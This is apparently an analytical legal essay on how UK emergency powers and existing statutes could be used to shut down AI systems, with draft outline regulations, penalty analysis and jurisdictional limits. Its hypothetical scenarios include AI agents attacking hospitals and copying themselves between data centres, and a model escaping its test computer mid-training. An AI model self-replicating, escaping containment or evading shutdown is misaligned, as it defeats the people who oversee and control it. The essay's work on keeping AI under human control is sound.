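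In *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK* (2021), the legal and constitutional scholars Moosavian, Walker and Blick also disagreed with the Lords committee. They argued that the committee underestimated the triple lock as a protection against overreaction, and that no minister had actually claimed that section 21(5) stood in the way. They described Part 2 as the most suitable law available and said the reasons for avoiding it "should not be tolerated". They may be a little too dismissive of the section 21(5) objection, since the Government made a looser version of it when it told MPs that "there were other options available".

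Even so, ministers could probably have met the necessity condition. Senior lawyers doubted in 2020 that the 1984 Act allowed ministers to confine a whole healthy population to their homes. The Court of Appeal ruled that it did, but not until that December. In March, ministers could reasonably have said they could not resolve the question without serious delay.

Most of the critics cared more about scrutiny than about the meaning of "necessary". Lord Sumption called the level of scrutiny the 2004 Act requires "extremely desirable", and thought ministers should have matched it whichever statute they used. Within weeks of the first lockdown, Blick and Walker accused the Government of evading the Act's safeguards, in an article that History & Policy (2020) summarised. The House of Lords Constitution Committee warned that Part 2 was no "panacea", because it grants much wider powers than the 1984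 Act and would have meant remaking the regulations every 30 days. But it thought that using Part 2 even briefly, while Parliament considered a proper Bill, could have improved oversight. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee also suggested using Part 2 in this way, as a "stop-gap".

A company fighting an order to stop training would quote Gove. Training is slow and warnings about AI have been public for years, so it looks much more like a developing threat than a sudden one. But ministers' legal opinions from 2020 would not bind a court, and those opinions were weak. The better argument against using Part 2 in 2020 was that a purpose-built statute, the 1984 Act, already existed. That argument does not apply to AI, which has no equivalent statute.

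### Saving British Steel in a day

By April 2025, Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel, had decided not to buy enough raw materials to keep the company's blast furnaces at Scunthorpe running. Letting them go cold would have permanently ended primary steelmaking there. Ministers recalled Parliament to sit on Saturday 12 April, and both Houses passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* that day.

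The Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 lets the Secretary of State give directions to a steel company in England whose equipment has gone out of use or might do so. If the company disobeys, or seems likely to, the Secretary of State may do anything the company could do with that equipment, and may enter its premises by force. Disobeying a direction without a reasonable excuse is a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison.

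According to Hansard's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill* (2025), Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, told MPs that the Bill "broadly replicates" what would apply under the 2004 Act, and that he was asking for their consent "rather than seeking to meet the threshold". He did not say which part of the threshold worried him, so this does not establish that ministers cannot use Part 2 when Parliament is able to act. The most likely problem is the definition of an emergency, because section 19's list of harms includes neither steel production nor employment, a difficulty that would not arise with an AI attack on hospitals.

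The steel case is more useful as a guide to how fast Parliament can legislate and what it gives up by doing so. The Commons began work at 11 am and had to finish by 2 pm. MPs complained that they had seen the Bill only 90 minutes before the sitting. The Bill had to cover the steel industry in general, because one about British Steel alone would have been "hybrid", a type of Bill with a much slower procedure. Ministers who wanted to stop one AI developer quickly would have the same problem. They would have to write a law for a whole class of developers and justify it to the others.

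Emergency regulations expire after 30 days at most, but the Steel Act has no expiry date. When an MP asked why, Reynolds said he did not want the powers "for a minute more than is necessary" and promised to keep the House informed. *Anything but Ironclad*, Ghazi's critique for the Constitution Society, describes several safeguards that peers suggested, including an expiry date, a report to Parliament every six months and regular debates on whether the powers were still needed. None came to a vote, because the minister in the Lords promised regular updates instead. Parliament does not have to approve the directions either.

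Ministers still had the powers fifteen months later, when they took British Steel into public ownership on 16 July 2026 (Railway Pro, *British Steel enters public ownership to safeguard UK steel industry*, 2026). They needed another Act to do so, which became law the day before. An AI Act passed in a single Saturday could easily leave ministers with long-lasting powers too, with more democratic approval at the start than emergency regulations have but much less control afterwards. That is a fairly good reason not to read a duty to try Parliament first into section 21.

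The government could avoid the choice by preparing a Bill in advance and letting Parliament examine it before any crisis. The House of Lords Constitution Committee recommended this for emergency legislation generally. The UK Government promised in its *Government response to the Lords Constitution Committee's report on COVID-19* to "always endeavour" to provide opportunities for such scrutiny.

### What existing powers could do to an AI system

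In its 2022 review, the Cabinet Office said that the Government turns first to emergency laws written for a particular sector, such as energy or water. Parliament has already examined those laws, and the people who must obey them are familiar with them. AI has no such law, so ministers would have to look for a law written for another purpose that could apply. The table lists the main candidates.

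| Existing power | Who can use it, and against whom | What it could do | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communications Act 2003, section 132 | Ministers, through Ofcom, against network and internet providers | Disconnect a data centre; perhaps block a foreign service | A model that keeps running without an outside connection |
| Electricity Act 1989, section 96 | Ministers, against electricity companies | Cut the power to a data centre | Dangers that do not affect electricity supply; backup generators |
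| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Ministers, against the parties to a deal | Stop or impose conditions on a takeover, or the sale of a model | A company that builds and runs its own model |
| Online Safety Act 2023, access restriction orders | A court, at Ofcom's request, against internet providers and app stores | Block UK access to a website or app | Many AI services; attacks by AI agents |
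| Product safety law | Regulators, against makers and sellers | Take a dangerous consumer product off the market | Most software sold on its own; all training |
| Police powers of entry | Police, against whoever occupies a building | Get into a data centre to save lives | Any express power to order a shutdown |

Ministers would probably look at section 132 of the *Communications Act 2003* first. The Secretary of State needs "reasonable grounds for believing that it is necessary" to act to protect the public from a threat to public safety or health, or in the interests of national security. The power requires neither an emergency nor a vote in Parliament. The Secretary of State directs Ofcom, the communications regulator, which must then suspend or restrict the provider's right to operate. The order can apply to one network, and it lasts indefinitely unless it specifies otherwise. The provider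 can object only afterwards.

Ministers could use this power to have a data centre disconnected from the internet within hours, if they knew which companies provided its connections. They might also be able to block access to a named foreign service by restricting internet providers' right to carry traffic to it. But the power works by taking away a provider's right to run a network, and it is uncertain whether ministers could use it to make every provider in the country filter its traffic.

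Section 132 of the *Communications Act 2003* probably does not reach AI developers as such, because a company that sells answers from a model is not in the business of carrying signals. It might, however, reach the networks inside their data centres. The Act's official notes define an electronic communications network as a transmission system for conveying signals, and section 132 is not limited to networks that serve the public. The cables that connect thousands of chips inside a data centre seem to fit that definition. Training a large model depends on those chips constantly exchanging results, so an order suspending the company's right to run its internal network would in effect halt training. The company would have a decent argument that Parliament never meant a telecoms statute to be used this way, and section 21(6) of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* covers this sort of legal doubt.

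Section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989 lets the Secretary of State, after consulting an electricity company, order it to do or not do a particular thing. The order must be meant to protect the security of electricity installations or to mitigate an emergency that could disrupt the electricity supply. Ministers could therefore tell the local network company to disconnect a data centre if AI agents running there were attacking the grid, but not if the agents were attacking only hospitals. Large data centres also have batteries and diesel generators that can often keep them running for a day or more after they lose mains power.

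The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is mainly for screening takeovers. Ministers may intervene when somebody gains control over a company or an asset, including valuable information such as software. They could therefore stop a foreign firm from buying a British developer or a copy of its model, and could freeze the deal while they investigated. A company that trains its own model on its own computers has not acquired anything. But most developers rent computers, and under the Act a person can gain control of an asset by acquiring a right to use it. A minister might argue that a contract for thousands of chips is an acquisition that threatens national security. That argument might succeed, but it would be a strange one to rely on when time was short.

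Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a court can make an access restriction order requiring internet providers and app stores to make a service harder to reach from the UK. Ofcom has to apply for the order and show that the service has broken its duties under the Act or, for an interim order, that it probably has. As passed, the Act covers services where users share content, search engines and pornography sites. A chatbot that searches the web may be covered, but a model that businesses reach through their own software probably is not. The duties concern illegal content and content harmful to children. Ofcom might therefore be able to use an order in the foreign-model case if the harm consisted of illegal images, but an order would be little use if people were using the model to break into a water company's computers.

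Product safety law has similar gaps. Under the General Product Safety Regulations 2005, regulators can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous consumer product. The regulations would cover a talking toy with a language model inside, but it is doubtful that software alone counts as a product. Medical devices have separate rules that do include software, so the medicines regulator could act against an AI system that misread scans. Neither set of rules applies to training, because a model still being trained has not been placed on the market.

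Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, police in England and Wales may enter any premises without a warrant to save life or prevent serious damage to property. They could use this power to enter a data centre during an attack on hospitals. But the power concerns entry and search, and does not expressly allow officers to turn off machines or order engineers to do so.

In urgent cases, ministers can also issue written directions under Part 1 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. These last up to 21 days and can be given only to Category 1 responders, not to AI developers. The Cyber Bill, which was still before the Lords in autumn 2026, would let ministers give national security directions to some technology companies. If Parliament passes it, ministers will have a better alternative to Part 2, so they may find it harder to show that Part 2 is necessary.

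### Necessity in the attack case

Before considering legislation in the attack case, officials would ask the company that runs the data centre to turn the agents off. The company would very likely agree. If turning them off ended the attack, emergency regulations would not be necessary, because ministers would have nothing left to make provision about.

A phone call could realistically fail. The operator may not know which of its thousands of machines are running the agents. It may refuse to shut down the whole building because other customers, perhaps including banks or other hospitals, would lose their services and sue. The agents may have copied themselves to data centres belonging to several companies, not all of them willing to help. Regulations could then do things that a request cannot, such as requiring every operator to search for copies or protecting those who comply from legal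 claims.

Ministers would still have to consider existing powers. They could use section 132 to disconnect the data centre and section 96 to cut its power. Both would apply because the agents are attacking electricity systems, and together they might work well against a single building. But disconnecting the data centre would not help if the agents had already planted malicious code in the hospitals' own computers, and its generators would keep the machines running after a power cut. Neither power would require anyone to preserve evidence or hand over information about the model. Ministers could therefore say that existing law "might be insufficiently effective", and a judge would probably not disagree while hospitals were without their systems.

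The need would also be urgent on any interpretation. Parliament could not pass an Act in the few hours available, even at the speed it passed the steel legislation, unless ministers had a Bill ready.

It would be sensible to use the existing powers at once, since they can take effect before anyone has finished drafting regulations, and then use Part 2 for whatever they leave undone. This would also strengthen the legal case, because a minister who had already tried to disconnect the building could point to what had actually gone wrong instead of relying on what "might" go wrong. If the disconnection succeeded completely, regulations to halt the same agents would be difficult to justify, although ministers might still need some to stop the company from restarting them.

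### Necessity and urgency in the training case

Existing law gives ministers less power to act in the training case. There is no attack on the electricity supply, so section 96 does not apply. Nor is there a product, an online service that has broken its duties, or a takeover, so the powers that depend on those do not apply either. Section 132 might apply, since a threat to public safety is enough, but only on the unusual reading that a data centre's internal cables are a network that ministers can suspend. Disconnecting the building from the internet would be legally easier and might be a very good idea if the fear is that the model will escape, but training could continue without an outside connection. So if ministers are right that the training is dangerous, they could show that they need new provision to stop it.

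Whether the need is urgent depends on what ministers have just learned. Suppose officials have known for six months that a company was planning an unusually large training run, and government scientists disliked the idea from the start. Ministers would have had time to go to Parliament, and a sudden claim of urgency would look like an attempt to bypass it. The Government's arguments from 2020 would most weaken their case for emergency powers in this situation, because the threat would have developed slowly and in full view.

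Suppose that a saved copy of the model broke out of its test computer on Tuesday, and the company intends to resume training on Wednesday. The general risk was foreseeable, but nobody knew until Tuesday that this model could break out. The need to act before Wednesday is urgent in the ordinary sense. It would probably still be urgent even if ministers should have legislated years earlier, because section 21(4) concerns only how soon the provision is needed.

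A court might still ask what exactly is urgent. If the danger comes from running the model where it could escape, the urgent need may be to isolate the computers for a few weeks, while a ban on all further training may be able to wait for Parliament. Ministers would do better to use emergency regulations only for the part of the problem that cannot wait. Regulations that stopped the run for 30 days while Parliament debated a Bill would fit section 21 much better than regulations meant to settle the model's future. They would also be the kind of stop-gap that the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee had in mind for the pandemic.

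## What emergency regulations could order AI companies and data centres to do

Section 22 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* would let ministers order an AI company or a data centre to do almost anything that Parliament could order by statute. They could ban people from running a particular model, take over a building, instruct the engineers there by telephone and send soldiers to guard it. But officials would have to specify within hours which software had to stop, in words a court could apply. Section 23 also sets low limits on criminal penalties, so regulations aimed at a very large company would need another means of enforcement.

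### How far section 22 goes

The person making emergency regulations may include any provision they are satisfied is "appropriate" for preventing, controlling or mitigating an aspect or effect of the emergency. Individual provisions do not have to pass the stricter test of necessity.

Under section 22(3), the regulations may do anything that an Act of Parliament or the royal prerogative could do. The prerogative is the set of powers that the Crown holds without a statute, such as issuing passports and deploying the armed forces. The Act then lists things that regulations may do, and the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* confirm that the list is not exhaustive.

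The list still matters. When MPs debated section 22 in February 2004, as clause 21 of the Bill, the minister Fiona Mactaggart told them that the more unusual a measure was, the less likely a court would be to accept it unless the list mentioned it, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 21* (2004). Where the list did cover a measure, a court would probably expect the regulations to keep to its terms. Ministers who wanted to halt an AI system would therefore be safest using measures on the list, which covers most of what they would need.

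### Bans and directions

The most useful entry is section 22(3)(h), which lets regulations "prohibit, or enable the prohibition of, other specified activities". It follows entries about movement, assemblies and travel, so a company might argue that the "other" activities must be similar, meaning things people do in public places. Mactaggart's examples count against this. She suggested that ministers might limit people to one bath a week during a severe water shortage, or stop a market trader from selling contaminated vegetables. If the power covers bathing at home, it very likely also covers running a computer program.

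Alistair Carmichael, a Liberal Democrat, thought the wording was far too wide. He compared it to the Scottish offence of breach of the peace, which he said people also defined as "Anything that two cops don't like the look of".

Section 22(4) widens the power further, because an activity is "specified" if the regulations name it or if somebody names it later in the way the regulations provide. Ministers could make regulations banning anyone from running the AI systems on an official list, then add a system to the list hours later. That would be useful against agents that copy themselves or change their software. But Parliament would vote on the power to make a list without seeing everything that officials later put on it.

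Regulations can also give the power to issue orders to ministers, the devolved governments, emergency coordinators and "any other specified person" (section 22(3)(a)). Patrick Mercer, a Conservative, feared that the last phrase could empower "any tinpot individual", but the committee voted seven to six to keep it. Mactaggart had in mind chief constables, council chief executives and army officers. In an AI emergency, the obvious choice would be a senior engineer from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

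These orders can be oral. The Bill originally allowed oral directions under Part 1 too, but the final Act requires those to be in writing. An official could therefore telephone a data centre at 3 am and give the engineer on duty a binding order under Part 2. The engineer would have good reason to hesitate, because AI can now imitate a particular person's voice, and a fake shutdown order would be an effective attack. The regulations should therefore give operators a way to check orders, such as a published number to ring back, and require officials to confirm each oral order in writing within a day.

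### Property, other laws and people

Under sections 22(3)(b) and (c), regulations may provide for the requisition, confiscation or destruction of property, "with or without compensation". Ministers could requisition a data centre and run it for a few days, or confiscate computers that held evidence of an attack. They could probably also order a company to destroy a model by deleting its weights. The Act does not define property, so the company might argue that weights are not property, but a regulation ordering deletion could instead rely on the general words of section 22(3).

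Ordering a company to delete a model is usually a bad idea in an emergency. Deletion cannot be undone after the regulations lapse, it destroys evidence, and it achieves little if another copy exists. Ordering the company to seal the model and not run it is nearly as safe and much easier to defend in court.

MPs disliked the words "or without compensation", and BT lobbied against them. Mactaggart replied that governments had paid compensation every time they used the 1920 Act, and that the words were for exceptional cases. As one example, she said that "if there were a complex virus, the internet could be suspended", and a novelist who had just sent off a manuscript might lose it. The example shows that in 2004 the Government thought Part 2 could be used to shut down computer networks because of dangerous software. It doesn't settle whether human rights law would require payment to an AI company.

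Section 22(3)(j) lets regulations set aside or change other Acts. The Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, makes it a crime to access somebody's computer without authority. If AI agents had copied themselves onto thousands of computers without the owners' knowledge, regulations could authorise government technicians to remove the copies remotely. Regulations could also protect a data centre from customers' lawsuits if it broke their contracts by obeying an order.

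Opposition MPs wanted to exempt about twenty constitutional statutes, from Magna Carta onwards, from this power. The Government refused, and the final Act protects only Part 2 itself and the Human Rights Act 1998. But TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 21* (2004) records Mactaggart saying on the second day of debate that emergency powers should not undermine "the constitutional fabric", and that ministers who needed to postpone an election should bring in a Bill. She expected courts to presume that Parliament had not given ministers the power to rewrite such laws. An AI halt would rarely come near this limit, unless ministers wanted to delay a vote because of fake recordings.

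Section 22(3)(k) lets regulations require a person or body to perform a function, which means any power or duty, including one that the regulations create. Ministers could order a company to search its computers for copies of a model, or order the few engineers who understood the model to help. Mactaggart explained that police chiefs had asked for a power of this kind because a modern digger is no use without somebody who can drive it, which had mattered less with the simpler machinery of 1920. A cluster of AI chips depends even more on skilled operators.

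BT also worried that ministers would make it send staff into danger, and it wanted health and safety laws protected. Mactaggart would not exempt these laws from emergency regulations, but said the Government would need a very good reason to set them aside. This could matter if staff were sent into a data centre where agents had tampered with the cooling or fire systems.

Section 22(3)(l) lets regulations enable the Defence Council, a committee of ministers and service chiefs, to authorise the use of the armed forces. Mactaggart expected soldiers mostly to support the civil authorities by supplying people and logistics. In an AI emergency they might guard a site, bring generators to hospitals or lend computer specialists to the police. They would probably be used mainly to repair the damage, because switching off computers does not take many people.

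### Outline regulations for the attack case

Regulations to stop the agents in the attack case might say, in outline:

1. **Emergency and area.** The minister describes the attack, makes the declarations that section 20(5) requires, and applies the regulations to all four parts of the UK.
2. **Target.** "The attacking agents" are the AI agents identified in a schedule by the accounts, programs and machines they use. The term includes copies and altered versions, and any system that the Secretary of State adds on reasonable grounds for believing that it is taking part in the attack.
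3. **Ban.** Nobody may run the attacking agents, or knowingly let anyone else run them on computers they control.
4. **Shutdown.** The company running the agents must stop them at once. If they are still running an hour later, the data-centre operator must disconnect the machines they are using, then that section of the building, then the whole building, going only as far as it needs to.
5. **Search.** Any data-centre operator that receives a notice must look for copies, report within six hours, and preserve its records and one sealed copy of what it finds.
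6. **Essential users.** Before disconnecting machines that support hospitals, emergency services, energy, water or payments, the operator must warn the users and give them time to switch to a backup. An authorised officer may shorten or cancel that time if waiting would put more lives at risk.
7. **Directions and entry.** Authorised officers may give orders, enter buildings, inspect computers and disconnect them if the operator does not.
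8. **Legal protection.** Nobody is liable to a customer for obeying the regulations.
9. **Offences.** It is an offence to break these rules or disobey an order without a reasonable excuse, or to obstruct an officer.
10. **Coordinators.** A senior minister must appoint the coordinators that section 24 requires.

Section 23(2) requires regulations to specify the areas they cover, and they should sensibly cover the whole UK if the agents can move. Over a 10-gigabit connection, a model that fills a terabyte of storage takes less than fifteen minutes to copy from Slough to Cardiff. If the regulations covered only England, they would not require a data centre operator in Cardiff to stop the model.

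If the regulations cover the whole UK, section 24 requires a senior minister to appoint an Emergency Coordinator for each of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and a Regional Nominated Coordinator for each English region. That makes twelve people if the nine regions still exist in law. Their main purpose is to help organisations work together under the regulations, and they must obey a senior minister's directions. According to Ready Scotland, the minister would in practice consult the First Minister about the Scottish appointment.

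Coordinators would be of little help in stopping software in a single building, but they might be very useful in dealing with the effects, for example by moving patients from hospitals without working computers to hospitals in the next region. Either way, regulations that left them out would break an express requirement of the Act, which could give a company grounds to challenge the regulations.

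### Problems with the definitions

A general definition of AI would be too wide for an emergency ban. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a power to shut down data centres and AI systems in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That covers the attacking agents, but also spam filters, software that reads X-rays and the systems banks use to detect fraud. A ban on running all of these would cause a second emergency. The definition is reasonable in Sobel's clause because ministers would choose which system to shut down.

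Sobel's clause also covers only systems available to "a substantial number of individuals" in the UK or to essential services. If a small group had built the attacking agents for its own use, they might fall outside that wording. The outline therefore identifies its target by its part in the attack, since the number of ordinary users is a poor guide to how much damage a system is doing.

Drafters would also have to distinguish the agents from the model they run on. An agent is a model combined with instructions, software tools and access to accounts. If the attackers were using a popular commercial model, a ban on running it might also disrupt the hospitals under attack. Banning only the attackers' accounts would do much less harm, though the attackers could open new ones. The regulations should target the model itself only if it is causing the attack or if the company cannot keep the attackers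 off it.

Investigators can identify an exact copy of the model by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file. But changing just one of the model's billions of weights produces a completely different fingerprint and has almost no effect on what the model can do. The ban therefore has to cover altered versions, and operators may be unable to tell whether a file is one. That is a good reason to punish only people who knowingly let the agents run.

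Regulations must also define which data centres they cover. The Cyber Bill would regulate data-centre services with a capacity of 1 megawatt or more, according to notes published by UK Parliament. That threshold makes sense for routine regulation, which imposes constant costs on every operator. But a megawatt is enough for several hundred powerful AI chips, and a single server with eight chips can run a capable model. The outline therefore has no minimum size, because in the attack case the agents could keep running in the many data centres below the Bill's threshold.

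The exemption for essential users may be the hardest part to get right. A blanket exemption for hospitals would protect any AI agents that had already broken into hospital computers, but without an exemption the shutdown might do more damage than the attack. Neither operators nor officials would be likely to have a complete list of the hospital systems in each building. The regulations can order people to compile one, but that takes time. They can also order an operator to use shutdown equipment, but that is little help if nobody has installed it. Sobel's clause would deal with some of these problems in advance by requiring data centres to install the equipment, set up secure communication channels and hold regular exercises.

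### How the draft would change for the training case

In the training case, the regulations would name one company and one model, and would need few exemptions because nobody yet depends on the model. There would probably be time to give orders in writing. But the company would want to carry on training, so drafters would have to expect its lawyers to look for gaps.

A ban on "training" would leave a loophole if it covered only adjustments to the model's weights. In the later stages of training, most of the computing can go into the model's attempts at tasks rather than adjusting its weights. A company could let a saved copy keep working on tasks for 30 days, store the results and make the adjustments as soon as the ban ended. The model would also be running code during those 30 days, and government scientists fear it might escape while doing so.

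The regulations should therefore ban both training and running the named model, including any saved copy, with specific exceptions. The company might be allowed to test the model on computers with no outside connection, with government scientists present. It would have to save the latest version before stopping, so that it could resume later, and hand over the records of the escape that caused the alarm. The regulations should also forbid anyone to send the weights out of the building, because the company could otherwise continue the same run in another country.

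A ban on a named model would have to cover its successors without covering everything the company does. The company might start a "new" model from a saved copy of the old one, or train a smaller model to imitate it. Banning any model "derived from" the named one would cover both but, read literally, might also cover an unrelated product trained on a few thousand of the model's answers. Ministers could reduce this problem by letting an official decide doubtful cases within a day.

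Ministers might also want to stop other companies from doing the same thing. The usual proposal is a compute threshold, which applies a rule to any training run that uses more than a fixed amount of calculation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Inspectors can estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips that each do 10^15 useful operations a second would reach 10^25 in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

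A computing threshold is a poor fit for emergency regulations. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a threshold based on last year's models may miss a dangerous model this year. It might also stop a large weather model that nobody considers dangerous. Drafters would also have to decide whether a company making small improvements to an existing model must count the computing used in all its earlier training. If ministers know which training run is dangerous, they should name it. They could use a threshold for a milder rule, such as requiring anyone above it to tell the government what they are training and how they have secured it.

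The *UK ASI Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence in the UK and to monitor, restrict and sometimes prohibit its "precursors". This would make the law depend on what a model could become. Whatever its merits in permanent law, that test would be very hard to use in an emergency, because officials and the company would disagree about whether a half-trained model was a precursor, and the dispute could easily last longer than the regulations.

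### What section 23 rules out

Besides the duty of proportion, section 23 sets some fixed limits:

- Regulations cannot make anyone provide military service.
- They cannot ban strikes or other industrial action.
- They can create only three kinds of offence: breaking the regulations, disobeying an order under them, and obstructing somebody who is carrying them out.
- Only a magistrates' court, or a sheriff in Scotland using the simpler "summary" procedure, can try these offences.
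- The maximum sentence is three months in prison and a fine at "level 5 on the standard scale".
- Regulations cannot change criminal procedure, Part 2 of the Act or the Human Rights Act 1998.

The ban on military service would stop ministers from conscripting AI engineers into an army cyber unit, but they could still order the same engineers to help as civilians. The protection for strikes could cause more difficulty. Mercer wanted an exception for strikes that endangered life, but Douglas Alexander, the Cabinet Office minister, replied that it was already a crime to break a contract of employment wilfully and maliciously while knowing that this would probably endanger life (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 22*, 2004). So if data-centre staff were on strike when an attack began, ministers could not order them back to work, though some might be committing an offence by staying out. The protection might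 also cover a company's engineers who stopped work together in protest at a training halt. Regulations should therefore let officials bring in other people to do the work.

The maximum level 5 fine is £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland. In England and Wales it has been unlimited since March 2015, when a change made by the Legal Aid, Sentencing and Punishment of Offenders Act 2012 came into force. That change covers regulations under Part 2 because it applied to powers to create offences as well as to existing offences. A company that ignored a training halt would therefore risk a fine of up to £5,000 per offence in Edinburgh and an unlimited fine in London.

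Ministers could choose to make breaches strict liability offences, which would punish even people who did not know they were breaking the rules. Mactaggart said that most offences would require a guilty state of mind, such as recklessness or negligence, but that the Government wanted the option of strict liability. Peers were uneasy, and Lord Avebury described a driver who parks legally, goes on holiday and becomes a criminal when new regulations ban parking in the area (Hansard (2004)). Baroness Scotland of Asthal, for the Government, pointed to an existing defence for people who break regulations that the government has neither published nor taken reasonable steps to publicise. An AI ban would put small web-hosting firms in a similar position to the driver, because they might not know that their machines held a copy of the agents.

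### Whether the penalties would work

Parliament seems to have set the penalties with individuals in mind. Peers gave examples involving parked cars and people who refused to leave a cordoned area, and Baroness Scotland thought only the most severe breaches would deserve the maximum three months in prison.

An AI company training a model on 10,000 chips rented at £2 an hour each would spend £20,000 an hour on them, so a £5,000 fine would equal the cost of fifteen minutes of training. Even if officials issued a new order every hour and prosecuted each refusal separately, the fines would add only 25% to the cost of the chips. In England and Wales, a court could in principle impose a fine large enough to hurt the company. But magistrates rarely deal with sums of that size, the company would almost certainly appeal, and the trial might not start until months after the regulations had lapsed.

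Prison is a stronger threat than a fine, since a company cannot serve the sentence for its managers. Many statutes make directors guilty of a company's offence if they agreed to it. Emergency regulations probably could not do this, because section 23(4) allows only the three kinds of offence. Drafters could achieve much the same by placing the duty to stop on named senior managers as well as on the company, so each manager who ignored it would personally commit an offence.

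Most companies would probably obey anyway. In the attack case, the data-centre operator would have little reason to refuse once a legal order protected it from its customers' claims. In the training case, a company might expect to lose its lead over competitors if it stopped, and might believe that the government's scientists were wrong. But its staff, lenders and insurers would be reluctant to help it break the law, and it would risk losing public contracts. Its best option would usually be to stop and challenge the regulations in court. The penalties matter most if the company believes that the benefit of a few more days of training would outweigh any penalty a magistrate could impose.

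Ministers might try to avoid the cap by creating civil penalties, which a regulator imposes without a criminal trial. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, these can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. The wording arguably permits this, because section 23(4) restricts only offences and an Act of Parliament could create such a penalty. I doubt it would survive a challenge, on Mactaggart's own account of how courts would read the list. Section 22(3) deals expressly with punishing disobedience, and Parliament set low limits on that punishment. A court would probably see a civil penalty of billions of pounds as a way around those limits.

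### Other ways to enforce an order

A High Court injunction is a more promising route. This is an order to do or stop doing something, and a judge can grant one at night if the matter is urgent. Disobeying it is contempt of court, for which a judge can impose an unlimited fine, seize a company's assets or imprison individuals for up to two years.

Under section 10, ministers can go to the High Court if somebody fails to perform a duty under Part 1. Part 2 has no equivalent, but section 22(3)(n) lets regulations give jurisdiction to a court, so the drafters could add a similar power. The company might object that this also evades the three-month limit, but the objection is weaker than it is for civil penalties. Contempt is not an offence created by the regulations, and the punishment is for defying a judge who can first hear the company's side. In Scotland, the Court of Session can make an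 order similar to an injunction, called an interdict.

Ministers could also act without the company's cooperation. The outline for the attack case lets officers enter a building and disconnect the machines. They would need people who know which machines to disconnect, or who are willing to disconnect them all. If the developer rents its computers, ordering the owner of the building to cut off that customer may work better than any threat to the developer, because the owner has little to gain by refusing.

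Cutting the electricity is cruder. Regulations could order the local network company to disconnect the site, without the limits in the Electricity Act 1989 on when ministers can give such an order. They could also ban the operator from starting its generators and fuel companies from delivering diesel. The chips would stop once the batteries ran out, but so would everything else in the building, including any systems that store hospital records. Cutting the power therefore makes more sense in the training case, if the company has the site to itself, than in the attack case, where other customers are more likely to share the building.

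If the company still refused, ministers could requisition the site. Regulations modelled on the steel legislation of 2025 could put an appointed manager in the company's place, with control of its staff, passwords and security systems. The manager could then halt the training, save the latest version of the model and lock the company out of its computers. That would stop work at the site, but not work on any copy of the weights the company already had on servers abroad.

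## How far a UK order would reach

How much Part 2 can achieve depends on where the damage is threatened and where the people who would have to obey are located. An emergency can start anywhere in the world, but emergency regulations have effect only in the UK and the seas around it, so an order to seal a model in Slough would not affect a copy in Virginia. This limit hardly matters in the attack case, because the agents are running in a British data centre, but in the foreign-model case it almost entirely determines what an order could achieve.

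### Where regulations have effect

Section 19(6) of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* allows for an emergency that begins abroad, but it concerns only the event or situation, not where the regulations apply. Under section 23(2), the regulations must name the areas where they have effect, which need not be the areas in danger. If AI agents in a Slough data centre were attacking hospitals only in Wales, ministers would have to name the South East, because the operator is there. They would probably name Wales too, so they could give orders to the hospitals.

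Regulations can also cover the sea next to a named area, out to the edge of the continental shelf (sections 22(3)(o) and 31(2)). This could matter because undersea cables carry most of Britain's internet traffic with other countries, and Microsoft ran a sealed data centre on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. The Isle of Man and the Channel Islands are not part of the UK, so regulations would not cover data centres there.

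Section 35 extends the Act to the whole UK, but this does not determine whose conduct regulations made under it can govern. A statute that is law only in the UK can still apply to what people do elsewhere. For instance, English courts can try a British citizen for a murder in Brazil. But courts presume that a statute does not govern what foreigners do abroad unless Parliament makes clear that it does.

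The Supreme Court applied this presumption in 2021, in a case brought by KBR, Inc, an American engineering company. The Serious Fraud Office had a statutory power to demand documents, and its officials handed a demand to a KBR executive at a meeting in London. The court held that the power, though broadly worded, did not cover documents kept abroad by a foreign company that had never done business in the UK.

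Ministers would have a better argument for applying an order overseas than the Serious Fraud Office did, because section 22(3) lets regulations do anything an Act could do. An Act could in theory ban conduct abroad, such as smoking in the streets of Paris. But every area that section 23(2) lets ministers name is in the UK or next to it, and section 22(3)(o) would be unnecessary if regulations could already apply anywhere.

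Part 2 also lacks the kind of wording that Parliament can use to cover foreign companies. The Cyber Bill, for example, applies to businesses that offer services into the UK even if they are established overseas, according to the law firm Foot Anstey's briefing *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill*. The Government proposed going further when it tabled an amendment on AI on 19 October 2026, the date given in Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and penalise those that do not cooperate.

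A court would probably allow regulations that ban anyone, including an American company, from supplying a named model to users in the UK, because the supply happens at least partly there. It probably would not allow regulations that order the company to switch the model off in Virginia for users elsewhere.

### Foreign companies with British offices

A developer with a London office is easier to find and punish. OpenAI and Anthropic both have one, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. But the office usually belongs to a British subsidiary, which is legally a separate company. The subsidiary must obey UK regulations but may be unable to stop a model its parent runs. A London engineer who could shut the model down would have to do so if ordered, but one without access would have a reasonable excuse for not complying. The parent could lock the whole London office out of its systems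 within minutes.

Regulations could forbid researchers in London to continue controlling a training run on computers in Texas, because they would be doing that work in the UK. But their colleagues in California could take over the run within hours.

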